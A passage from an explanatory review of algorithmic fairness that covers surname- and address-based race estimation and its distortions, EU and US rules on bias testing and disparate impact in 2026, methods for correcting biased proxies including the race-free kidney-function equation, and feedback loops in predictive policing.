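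The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, note that this assumption often fails, for instance because relatives with the same surname live near each other. Also, when a surname is missing from the census table, BISG has only a generic estimate to start from. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) replaces that estimate with a prediction from a model trained on the surnames in the table.

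*STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG gets the race of 15.1% of Florida voters wrong. It also cites a study by Argyle and Barber, who found that BISG often misclassifies members of racial minorities as White if they live in affluent neighbourhoods. In a lending audit, this could move some of the best-qualified minority applicants into the White group and make the approval gap look larger than it is.

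### How estimated membership distorts a gap

An auditor has to turn the probabilities from BISG into a comparison between groups. One way is thresholding, which puts each person in a single group, such as the most likely one. Another is weighting, which splits each person between the groups, so the applicant above would count as 0.63 of a member of A and 0.37 of a member of B.

The choice between thresholding and weighting can make a large difference to the measured gap. A hypothetical bank has 1,000 "likely-A" applicants, each with an 80% chance of belonging to A, and 1,000 "likely-B" applicants, each with a 20% chance. These probabilities are accurate. The bank approves 44% of the likely-A applicants and 56% of the likely-B applicants. Thresholding gives a gap of 12 percentage points. Weighting gives approval rates of 0.8 × 44% + 0.2 × 56% = 46.4% for A and 53.6% for B, a gap of 7.2 points.

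Both estimates could be far too low. If the bank approves 40% of A and 60% of B, regardless of name and address, it will approve 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44% of the likely-A applicants and 56% of the likely-B applicants, exactly as observed. The true gap is then 20 points. An auditor could recover it with a regression that finds the two group approval rates that best fit the bank's decisions.

But the bank might instead decide by neighbourhood, approving 44% of applicants in the likely-A areas and 56% in the likely-B areas, whatever their race. The true gap is then 7.2 points. Weighting gives this figure, but the regression gives nearly three times as much. The auditor would see the same data in both cases, so they couldn't tell which method to trust.

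Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, compared these methods on 54,248 mortgage applications made in the Los Angeles area in 2023. Mortgage records include race, so they knew the true gap, but the records don't include surnames. They drew a surname for each applicant from the census figures for that person's race, and repeated this 10,000 times. The approval rate for Black applicants was 86.9% of the rate for White applicants. Thresholding and weighting both understated the gap, giving estimates closer to 100%. The typical error was 10.6 percentage points for weighting with standard census figures, and 2.2 points for regression with census figures adjusted for applicants' incomes.

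That comparison is between the worst and best combinations, and some of the improvement came from the income adjustment. Hispanic people made up 45% of the area's population but only 17% of the mortgage applicants, so unadjusted census figures did not match the applicant pool. The test also favored regression because the invented surnames depended only on race. In a separate simulation, where living in one area changed the chance of approval by around 30 percentage points, regression did worse than the simpler methods. Fisher and colleagues work for Stratyfy, a vendor whose customers could use such methods.

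Xin and colleagues used real names, from the registration records of 1.85 million voters in North Carolina. The records include self-reported race, and the researchers added the average car insurance premium for each voter's ZIP code, age group and sex. They then labelled each voter with the most likely race, using a version of BISG that also considers first names. This method labelled only 65% of the 433,825 Black voters correctly, and labelled 140,072 of them (32%) as White. Xin and colleagues report an accuracy of 73.9% for Black voters, but this is the share of people labelled Black who were Black.

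By self-reported race, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters. Labelling errors alone would reduce this gap. About 22% of the people labelled Black were White, which lowers that group's average to $2.08 above the true White average. About 11% of the people labelled White were Black, and they and smaller numbers from other groups raise that group's average by $0.37. The expected gap between the labelled groups is therefore $1.71.

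The gap between the labelled groups was $3.42, larger than the true one, because the method tends to assign people to whichever race predominates in their ZIP code. Comparing the labelled groups therefore partly compares Black and White neighbourhoods. The study may exaggerate this effect, since its premiums were ZIP code averages and not the prices that individual drivers paid. After adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with estimated race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74).

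Earlier studies also found BISG both overstating and understating racial gaps. Xin and colleagues cite two studies, Baines and Courchane (2014) and Zhang (2018), in which BISG exaggerated the gaps in mortgage data. Fisher and colleagues cite Greenwald and colleagues' study of small-business loans, in which the researchers found a gap in approval rates of 1.4 percentage points when they weighted with BISG and 2.3 points when they estimated race from images.

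Errors of this size can decide a legal case. In 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered Ally, a car lender, to pay borrowers $80 million for discriminatory pricing, in a case that relied on estimates of race. A gap found with BISG is a good reason to investigate a lender, so Republican staff on a House committee went too far when they later called the CFPB's approach "junk science". But Xin and colleagues are right that such tests can't settle whether a lender discriminated, and a small gap doesn't clear the lender either.

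Using group probabilities instead of assigned labels does not help much if the probabilities carry little information about some groups. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) tested this on the Adult income data by hiding race and estimating it with an off-the-shelf model. The estimated income disparity was 0.034, compared with a true value of 0.028, for the contrast between racial groups that the data could measure best. The estimates for the other two contrasts were far off.

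Estimated groups can also mislead a developer who uses them to correct a model. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model can treat estimated groups equally while treating the real groups unequally. For example, the invented bank could approve 500 likely-A applicants, including all 200 members of B in the likely-A group, and 500 likely-B applicants, all of them members of B. It would appear to treat the two groups equally, but it would have approved 70% of B and 30% of A.

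Imprecise estimates of group membership also affect tests for proxy features. They make an area where nearly everyone belongs to one group look more mixed than it is, so a postcode that reveals membership may pass the test. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* recommends lowering the test's threshold to compensate.

### Self-report, third parties and bounds

The alternative is to ask people which groups they belong to. LinkedIn does this with a voluntary survey, but only about 6% of its US members have stated their race or ethnicity (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026, *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*). Those who answer may also differ from those who don't. The LinkedIn team tried to correct for this statistically, and the results were right in direction but unreliable in size.

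LinkedIn therefore combines the survey answers with BISG, and designed the system so that nobody sees a member's identity, estimated race and results together. One team holds the race estimates, and the product team holds the results to be tested, such as how well a model ranked each member. Both teams encrypt the member IDs so that they can match their records without revealing who is in them. The first team adds up the encrypted results, weighted by the race probabilities, and the product team decrypts only the totals for each group. The teams then delete the individual data. For extra protection, the system randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers before using them.

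LinkedIn has used the system on two ranking models and found no statistically significant racial disparities. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the system uses weighting, which understated the gap in the Los Angeles test. LinkedIn also counts a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap, which is stricter than the usual test for statistical significance. For one of the models, it combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into a single group, so a disparity affecting only one of these groups could have gone unnoticed.

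The method would be hard to use in Europe. The United States has standard racial categories and census tables that use them. European countries have no shared categories, and the distinctions that matter most, such as migration status, religion or Roma descent, vary between countries. Osoba and colleagues think a measurement can be unsound from the start if people don't agree on what the groups are.

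An organisation can also ask a trusted third party to hold the group data and run the comparison. Airbnb uses an outside partner to estimate guests' race when it measures racial differences in how often hosts accept them. Xin and colleagues cite a 2023 British government report that recommended such intermediaries, which they consider potentially more reliable than estimating race from names. But the third party needs good data of its own, and *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) notes that such data remains hard to access in practice.

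If no one has the group data, an auditor can still calculate the largest and smallest gaps between groups that are consistent with what is known. *Beyond Internal Data* does this by combining separate datasets, none of which has all the necessary information. For example, a bank might have its applicants' postcodes and its decisions about them, while the census has postcodes and race.

Of the invented bank's 1,000 likely-A applicants, 800 belong to A and 200 to B. The bank approved 440 of them, so at most 200 of those approvals went to members of B and at least 240 to members of A. If members of B received those 200 approvals and all 560 approvals among the likely-B applicants, the bank approved 760 of the 1,000 members of B and 240 of the 1,000 members of A, a gap of 52 points in B's favour. At the other extreme, it approved 640 members of A and 360 of B, a gap of 28 points in A's favour.

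These bounds require no assumptions about how the bank decides, but they are too wide to show even which group it favours. Better information about membership would narrow them. If the probabilities were 99% and 1% instead of 80% and 20%, the gap would be between 10 and 14 points against A. An auditor can also narrow the bounds by making assumptions, but should state them.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* also recommends that auditors report how much their results normally vary from one run to the next, so that readers can judge whether missing data changed the conclusion. Auditors should also give results for each group separately, since a gap between groups can close because the model has become worse for everyone.

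### Privacy and the law

Recording race or health to check for bias creates risks for the people the check is meant to protect. Someone could identify individuals from the results, use the data to discriminate, or keep it and later use it for another purpose. Osoba and colleagues note that these risks grow as an organisation collects more data and keeps it longer. Yet an organisation that collects none of this data may never discover that its system is biased.

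European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so bias by sex or age is easier to check for. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception that let developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, use special-category data to detect and correct bias.

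The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a. The new exception also covers deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, and both providers and deployers of other AI systems. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model can now use the exception to test the model on its own customers. The amendment has been in force since 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

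Anyone who relies on Article 4a must show that using the data is strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
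- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Some of these conditions could make good checks harder. The ban on access by other parties may prevent developers from sharing the data with an independent auditor. Under the deletion rule, a developer who retests the system a year later may have to collect the data again. Article 4a also doesn't require anyone to answer a question about their ethnicity, so low response rates will remain a problem.

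In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that sensitive data still be used only where strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and strong safeguards, the National Law Review reported. According to Mondaq, they also supported simplifying the AI Act as long as this did not weaken fundamental rights. The final text keeps the strict-necessity test for everyone. It justifies the wider exception by calling bias detection a "substantial public interest", and gives the example of scoring tools that could wrongly deny some groups public permits or licences. But it does not require the newly covered organisations to look for bias.

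Public authorities in Britain have a legal duty to consider how their policies affect people with protected characteristics. In September 2024 the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which took over the work of the body that investigated St George's, revised its guidance on how this duty fits with data protection law. It added examples of data that can stand in for protected characteristics. UKAuthority's *AI focused update for equality guidance* reports that processing such data has to comply with both the duty and data protection law. A council that analyses postcodes or surnames instead of ethnicity therefore still has to meet both requirements.

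The EHRC has since looked at private companies too, including LinkedIn's tools for targeting job adverts. The ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, which announces a talk by the EHRC official who led that work, warns that an advertiser's choice of employer, education or group membership can act as a hidden proxy. Such targeting could steer women towards care and administrative jobs and men towards better-paid technical ones. LinkedIn's encrypted race checks would not detect this because they cover only US members and do not measure differences by sex.

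## Ways to correct a biased proxy and what each costs

A developer who has found a biased proxy can change the model's inputs, its target, its training or the decisions people make from its scores. Removing a bad feature or replacing a bad target addresses the cause. Lowering the cut-off for one group changes the decisions but leaves the scores as biased as before. Developers often have to adjust the decisions instead of fixing the cause, because a fix may require a measurement that nobody has.

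### Removing or adjusting a feature

The simplest correction is to delete the feature and retrain the model. Fagan argues that a lender should always do this if the model predicts equally well without the proxy. In Fagan's invented example, changes of last name and the number of joint bank accounts predict default only because they indicate that an applicant is divorced. A statistician then finds that military service predicts default just as well and is unrelated to marital status, so the bank can use it instead without losing accuracy.

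Real features are rarely so easy to replace. Deleting a postcode may lose useful information about local house prices, and it may do little to reduce bias if other features also reveal race.

Coarsening a feature keeps some of its predictive value. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* gives the example of credit history length, which helps predict repayment but also reveals age. A lender could cap it at ten years, so that applicants aged 40 and 70 with long histories look the same. The lender could then no longer distinguish ten years of history from thirty, which may not matter much. But the cap doesn't affect young applicants, whose short histories still reveal their age.

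Sharma also proposes an automatic version, called a feature adjuster, which changes each person's value by a different amount:

adjusted value = original value + *g*(the person's other features)

Here *g* is a small model that calculates the correction from features that are not themselves proxies. Training looks for the *g* that minimises

*M*² + λ × (average squared correction)

*M* approximates the result of Sharma's proxy test, which is the highest share of group members in any region of the feature. The developer chooses λ, and a lower λ lets *g* change people's values more to hide their group.

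The proxy test can't guide training directly because it sorts people into regions with fixed boundaries. A small change in one person's value usually leaves that person in the same region, so the test gives the training algorithm no information about whether the change was in the right direction. Sharma therefore spreads each person across several regions, with the most weight on the nearest, and replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation, so that every small correction changes *M* slightly.

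Training the adjuster requires data on group membership, but using it does not. The adjuster calculates the correction from the other features, and the lender's model receives only the adjusted value. This works because the other features together help predict group membership, even if each reveals little by itself. The adjuster shifts the values of people who resemble group members, so that the members' values no longer cluster in one range.

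In the test on invented data, a fifth of people belonged to the group. For the three versions of the feature that counted as proxies, adjusting the feature lowered the highest group share in any region from 0.83–0.95 to at most 0.45. When the feature was a strong predictor, including it raised the AUC by 0.042 to 0.051 over removing it. The adjusted feature kept 68% to 88% of that gain when *g* was a neural network and 79% to 90% when it was a set of decision trees. When the feature was a weak predictor, the share kept ranged from 39% to 137%, mostly because of random variation in a very small gain.

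The test on California census data used education to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Having no high-school diploma was a proxy for "some other race", a group that made up nearly 12% of people. The table shows results for the neural network, with random noise as a comparison.

| Version of the education feature | Highest group share | AUC gain over removal | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
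| Original | 0.29 | 0.0102 | 100% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.0091 | 89% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.0079 | 77% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.0052 | 51% |
| Moderate random noise added | 0.26 | 0.0011 | 11% |
| Strong random noise added | 0.20 | −0.0003 | none |
| Removed | 0.11 | 0 | 0% |

The adjuster clearly works better than adding noise, which destroys the useful information long before it hides group membership. But removing education would have lowered AUC by only about 0.01, so a developer might reasonably prefer that simpler correction. The adjuster is more attractive when the feature is a strong predictor, but the only evidence for this comes from invented data.

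Like the proxy test, the adjuster handles one feature at a time, so it can miss combinations. Sharma reports accuracy and group shares but not selection rates, so it is unclear whether more members of the group would get loans. If the lender has to estimate race from names and addresses, the method is unreliable for postcode, because the address was already used to estimate race. Two people who left school without a diploma can also end up with different values for education, which would be hard to explain to a rejected applicant.

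Sharma suggests that a similar system could screen text before it reaches a language model, removing references to a group or rewriting dialect as standard English. Researchers have done little to check whether such rewriting preserves the meaning.

### Changing what the model learns

A developer who finds a biased target has to replace it. Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model on chronic conditions instead of costs, which nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. Replacing the target addresses the cause of the bias and requires no data on group membership when the model is in use. The difficulty is mainly in finding or collecting a better measure, which may take years if the outcome is something like long-term health.

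Reweighting keeps the target but changes how much each training example counts. In a standard method by Kamiran and Calders (2012), each combination of group and outcome gets a weight equal to the share of records it would have if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by its actual share. For the invented bank that approved 60% of group A and 30% of group B, the weights are as follows.

| Past applicants | Actual share of records | Share if group and approval were unrelated | Weight |
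|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 30% | 22.5% | 0.75 |
| A, rejected | 20% | 27.5% | 1.38 |
| B, approved | 15% | 22.5% | 1.50 |
| B, rejected | 35% | 27.5% | 0.79 |

With these weights, both groups have an approval rate of 45%. A model trained on postcode would predict 45% in both North and South, eliminating the gap of 19.2 percentage points that remained after the group column was deleted.

If prejudiced loan officers caused the original difference, reweighting removes the effect of their prejudice from the training data. But if the records showed repayments, and 60% of A and 30% of B had repaid, the reweighted model would underestimate A's chance of repaying and overestimate B's, and some members of B would get loans they couldn't afford. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the developer needs other evidence about why the groups differ. Amsterdam used reweighting on a model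 for detecting welfare fraud.

A third approach penalises the model during training if its output reveals group membership. In adversarial debiasing, which Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell described in 2018, the developer trains a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's prediction. The first model learns to predict the target while making the second model fail, and the developer chooses how to weight the two aims. Like Sharma's adjuster, the system needs group data in training but not in use.

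This changes the result but not its cause. If the groups repay at different rates, an accurate score will reveal something about group membership, so hiding the group completely makes the predictions less accurate. If the second model is also given the true outcome, the penalty applies only to differences in error rates. That preserves more accuracy but assumes the recorded outcomes are correct.

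The penalty can also make the model treat people arbitrarily. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) give the example of an employer that hires on work experience, where the men in its data have more experience than the women. Without using sex as an input, a model can narrow the gap between the men's and women's averages by giving credit for long hair, which is more common among women but irrelevant to the job. This benefits men with long hair and disadvantages women with short hair. Few people would call that fairer, even though the gap is smaller.

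### Setting a different cut-off for each group

An organisation can leave the model alone and use different cut-offs for different groups. This takes little effort and can be done with any model, including one bought from a vendor. It is also usually the most accurate way to equalise a chosen measure with a given set of scores, because it uses group membership directly rather than a rough substitute such as hair length.

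Equalizing true positive rates can still be expensive. In the earlier example of a bank whose scores were either 80% or 20%, the true positive rate was 80% for group A and 50% for group B. To raise B's rate to 80%, the bank would have to lend to 48 of the 80 low-scoring members of B. About 10 of them would repay and 38 would default. Or it could lower A's rate to 50% by refusing about 19 high-scoring members of A, 15 of whom would have repaid.

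A more detailed score would reduce the cost, because the bank could choose people just below the old cut-off. But different cut-offs, like a penalty, can't correct a biased target. The bank must also know each applicant's group when it decides, and it openly treats some people with the same score differently by group. US law forbids lenders to do this with race or sex.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

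Many models can predict an outcome about equally well while approving different people. A developer can therefore train hundreds of models with different features and settings, discard the inaccurate ones, and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. US lawyers call the result a less discriminatory alternative. The models that Höltgen and Oliver trained without the protected attribute are simple examples.

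The search requires group data to compare the models, but the chosen model does not use that data. The search may address the cause of the bias, if the chosen model relies less on proxies, or only the result, if that model's errors happen to offset one another. It won't find a good model if every candidate predicts the same biased target.

Some of the apparent improvement will be luck. Suppose a lender tests 200 models in which group B's approval rate is really 80% of group A's, and each measurement has an independent random error of about 2 percentage points. The highest measured ratio will probably be more than 85%, though that model is no fairer than the rest. The lender should retest the model it chooses on new data.

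Fagan would use the comparison as a legal test that favors the model with less "total proxy power" when two models achieve a lawful goal equally well. When accuracy differs slightly, lawmakers could instead cap proxy power and refine the cap with experience. Sharma notes the opposing argument that a lender may reject an alternative that fails to meet its business objective, which the lender usually defines.

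People also disagree about who should search for alternatives. A lender knows its own model and data best, but has little reason to look hard for an alternative that could cost it money. Fagan would leave the search mainly to plaintiffs, provided they get enough data to test alternatives. But rejected applicants rarely have access to a lender's records.

### Taking race out of kidney-function equations

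In medicine, people have corrected a biased proxy on a national scale. The proxy was race itself, which doctors used in place of a physical trait they had not measured.

Healthy kidneys filter creatinine, a waste product from muscle, out of the blood. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is how much fluid the kidneys filter from the blood per minute. Measuring it directly takes hours, so laboratories usually estimate it from blood creatinine, age and sex. In the studies behind the older equations, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. Researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass, with little evidence, and added a multiplier for Black patients. In the widely used 2009 equation, the multiplier raised their estimated GFR by 15.9%.

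This made Black patients' kidneys look healthier, which mattered because US patients who are not on dialysis can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant only when their GFR falls to 20. A 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5 mg/dL had an estimated GFR of 17.9 under the 2009 equation if he was White and 20.8 if he was Black, so he could start accumulating waiting time only if he was White.

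Inker, Eneanya and colleagues published a replacement equation in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021, and a national task force of kidney specialists recommended it. The researchers refitted the equation without race instead of just deleting the multiplier. Both men in the example now have an estimate of 19.2. The researchers compared the old and new equations with direct measurements from about 4,000 people. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface.

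| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the multiplier would have put almost all of the error on Black patients, while refitting the equation divided it between the groups. The new equation is about as far off for Black patients as the old one was, but in the opposite direction, and it is less accurate for everyone else. At least 85% of estimates in both groups were still within 30% of the measured value.

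Clinicians disagreed about the direction of the error. A lower estimate can get a Black patient to a specialist or onto the transplant list sooner. It can also lead a doctor to reduce a dose of chemotherapy, withhold a drug such as metformin, or turn the person down as a living kidney donor. For other patients, a higher estimate can delay the diagnosis of kidney disease. No single equation based on creatinine avoids both problems.

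One correction is to use a better measurement. Cystatin C, a blood protein, depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Researchers found that equations using both substances without race were more accurate and had smaller differences between groups. The cystatin C test costs more, fewer laboratories offer it, and steroids and inflammation can affect the result. Still, this correction comes closest to measuring the trait doctors want to know about.

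The US transplant network banned race-based estimates in 2022, but changing the equation could not restore the waiting time that Black patients had already lost. Starting in January 2023, the network gave hospitals a year to find Black patients on their lists who would have qualified earlier without the multiplier, so that their waiting time could be backdated. The Associated Press reported that by mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 patients had received extra time, two years on average.

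Backdating moves some patients up the list and others down, because the number of kidneys stays the same. It also could not help people who had died, or those whose doctors had never referred them because the old estimate made their kidneys look too healthy.

### When a correction is itself disparate treatment

The transplant network used race to repair the harm caused by an earlier use of race. In lending and hiring, a similar correction could lead to a claim of disparate treatment.

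Using different cut-offs by race or sex is the most open to legal challenge, because a person's group directly changes the decision. Reweighting, penalties and Sharma's adjuster use group data only during development, and Sharma acknowledges that the law has not settled whether this is allowed. Replacing the target is probably the safest correction legally, because the developer can justify it regardless of its effect on any group, for example by saying that illness measures medical need better than cost does.

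Two pressures discourage lenders from searching for less discriminatory models. In US law, the main reason to search is liability for disparate impact. A lender can defend a policy that harms one group by showing a legitimate business need, but the defence fails if a less discriminatory policy could have met that need. Without disparate-impact claims, a lender would face less legal risk for never searching. Searching also requires the lender to compare results by race, which opponents say amounts to deciding by race.

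That argument draws on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because few minority candidates scored high enough, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment. Choosing between models before anyone has applied is different because no applicant loses a result they have already earned, but a court might consider the motive the same.

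The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-based admissions at Harvard made it even less clear when a choice of features is lawful and when it is an indirect racial preference. As Fagan explains, the majority reasoned that university places are limited, so favoring one applicant because of race disadvantages another. The Court also said that universities can't do indirectly what they may not do directly. Yet they can still recruit by family income or parents' education, even though both correlate with race.

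### The 2026 rollback in the United States

The CFPB changed its credit rule, Regulation B, on 22 April 2026, and the change took effect in July. The old rule recognised an "effects test" for disparate impact, but the new one states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for such a test. A neutral-looking criterion is now unlawful only if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics.

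Because of the word "advantaging", a lender that tries to correct a model by picking a feature because it will raise approvals for Black applicants might be using a forbidden proxy, even if the feature also predicts repayment. The rule also stops for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special credit programmes. Some lenders had used these programmes to reach groups that ordinary lending left out.

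The CFPB's main reason is the wording of the statute, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act largely because that law forbids landlords and sellers to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, which refers to effects. The credit statute has no such phrase. When the Federal Reserve added the effects test in 1977, it relied on congressional reports rather than the text. The CFPB also worries that lenders who fear disparate-impact claims consider race when they design policies and are less willing to try new ones.

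Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. The opponents included civil-rights and consumer groups, which asked the CFPB to keep the existing rule (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B) Proposed Rule*, 2025). Critics pointed out that a court setting punitive damages under the credit statute must consider how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replied that intent comes in degrees. Critics also argued that disparate impact is especially important for AI models, where intent is hard to prove, and that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders basing decisions on race to avoid liability.

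Their best legal argument is that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under similar wording. Another part of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, forbids discrimination "because of" race without mentioning effects, and the Court has read it to cover disparate impact. The CFPB answers that a nearby exemption for property appraisers would be pointless unless Congress had expected such claims, and that the credit statute has no similar exemption. The distinction is reasonable, but it is a narrow basis for reversing nearly 50 years of regulation. Two appeals courts have found that the credit statute allows disparate-impact claims and two more have assumed it, though the CFPB says none of them analysed the text closely.

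The Federal Trade Commission went further on 7 August, when its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* announced that the commission would no longer bring disparate-impact claims in any context. It also abandoned the theory that discrimination can count as an unfair business practice under its general consumer-protection law. The commission argues that almost every policy affects groups differently, so the only reliable way for a company to protect itself from such claims is "racial balancing". It cites a June 2026 Justice Department opinion that the government may not coerce employers into making race-motivated decisions.

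The FTC also calls BISG "dodgy" because of its error rates, though such errors can hide discrimination as well as exaggerate it. The commission says it will still bring disparate-treatment claims and examine neutral policies for hidden discriminatory intent. The campaign group Free Press, in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, disputes that the FTC lacks authority to bring disparate-impact cases over credit.

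On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second challenge to the credit rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. They are asking a federal court in Massachusetts to stop the rule's changes on disparate impact and special credit programmes, as well as its weaker ban on discouraging people from applying. Rouzer's announcement of the suit cites evidence that lenders deny mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to White applicants with similar credit scores and incomes. However, the rule changes least for mortgages, because the Fair Housing Act still applies to them, and matters more for car loans, credit cards and small-business loans.

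Lenders in those markets may still face disparate-impact claims under state law, which the federal rule does not change (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. California's legislature has also passed a bill to increase enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). Some lenders therefore asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own policies.

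A national lender could find the two sets of rules hard to reconcile. The FTC says its statement does not override state law, but that complying with state law will not necessarily protect a company from federal action. A lender that replaces its model to comply with California law may want a record showing that the new model predicts repayment at least as well as the old one.

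## Why a corrected system can become biased again after deployment

Developers test a correction on records that predate the corrected system. Once the system is in use, its decisions affect which new records are created. The population it scores also changes, and staff and applicants adjust to it. Any of these changes can bring back a gap between groups, even if nobody alters the model.

### Feedback loops in predictive policing

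In a feedback loop, a system's decisions shape the data its developer later uses to train or evaluate it. Much of the research on feedback loops concerns predictive policing, the use of past records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved. Police forces still do this, and *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police, in England, as a deployed example.

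PredPol, a US company founded in 2012, sold one of the best-known systems. The software divides a city into squares 500 feet wide and lists the riskiest ones for each shift. Its algorithm treats crimes like earthquakes, each of which makes another one nearby more likely for a while. The predicted crime rate in a square at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Here μ is the square's long-run rate, and the sum covers every earlier incident recorded there, at times *t*ᵢ. Each incident raises the prediction by an amount that depends on θ and fades faster when ω is larger. Although the formula does not use race, it leaves out crimes that the police never recorded.

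Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested what this algorithm would do with drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population matching the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across Oakland. In the police records, however, two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

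Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were about the same. They then assumed that police find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sends them, and added those crimes to the records for later days. With these records, the algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the areas it had already targeted.

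### Why more records do not correct the error

New data may not correct a biased starting record. For example, two districts, East and West, have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 incidents in East and 40 in West, perhaps because they used to patrol East more. The department now sends out 100 patrols a month in proportion to the records. Each patrol finds one incident, and police record incidents only where they patrol, so each month they add another 60 incidents in East and 40 in West.

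In the first month, 60 patrols record 60 incidents in East and 40 patrols record 40 in West. The totals are now 120 and 80, so East still has 60% of the records and gets 60% of the next month's patrols. After a year the totals are 780 and 520. The department has 13 times as much data as it started with but the same error, because the new records only reflect how it divided its patrols.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) added chance to this process by modelling it as an urn of coloured balls. For the two districts, the urn would start with 60 red balls for East and 40 black balls for West. Each day the department draws a ball to decide where to send its one officer, then puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

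When the crime rates are equal, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value. That value follows a Beta(60, 40) distribution, whose parameters are the starting counts. It averages 60% and is above 50% in about 98% of runs. The true crime rate affects only how quickly the share settles.

The problem is worse when crime rates differ. Ensign and colleagues proved that if a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the department will end up sending every patrol to the second. Each crime found there makes the department more likely to send another patrol, which can find more crime, so the district's share of patrols keeps growing.

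Calls from residents weaken the feedback loop because people can report crimes where there are no patrols. Ensign and colleagues compared Oakland's two busiest districts, where the busier one should have received 56.7% of the patrols. When the system used only incidents that officers found themselves, it eventually sent every patrol to that district. If calls and officers' discoveries count equally, the researchers' formula gives the district about 60%, which is still too high.

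### Discounting incidents from heavily patrolled places

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is for the department to discard some of the incidents that officers find, with a larger share discarded in districts that get more patrols.

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols in the first month | 60 | 40 |
| Incidents found | 60 | 40 |
| Share discarded | 60% | 40% |
| Incidents added to the records | 24 | 24 |
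| Total after one month | 84 | 64 |

Both districts now add the same number of incidents, as they should, because they have the same amount of crime. East's share of the records falls to 56.8% after one month and 51.7% after ten, and continues towards 50%. The method also works if the districts have different amounts of crime. If East had 50% more crime than West, its 60 patrols would find 90 incidents and the department would keep 36, compared with 24 in West, which is the correct ratio of 3 to 2. Alternatively, the department could keep every incident and give each one less weight where there are more patrols.

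The same filter worked on PredPol's own algorithm in a simulation. The forecasts varied around the correct share instead of varying wildly between runs. But Ensign and colleagues assumed that officers find crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much there is, and the filter may not work if that is false. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which districts where victims reported fewer of the crimes against them got too few predicted hotspots. The filter discards records from heavily patrolled places, which can't restore crimes that nobody reported.

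### Evidence from real patrols

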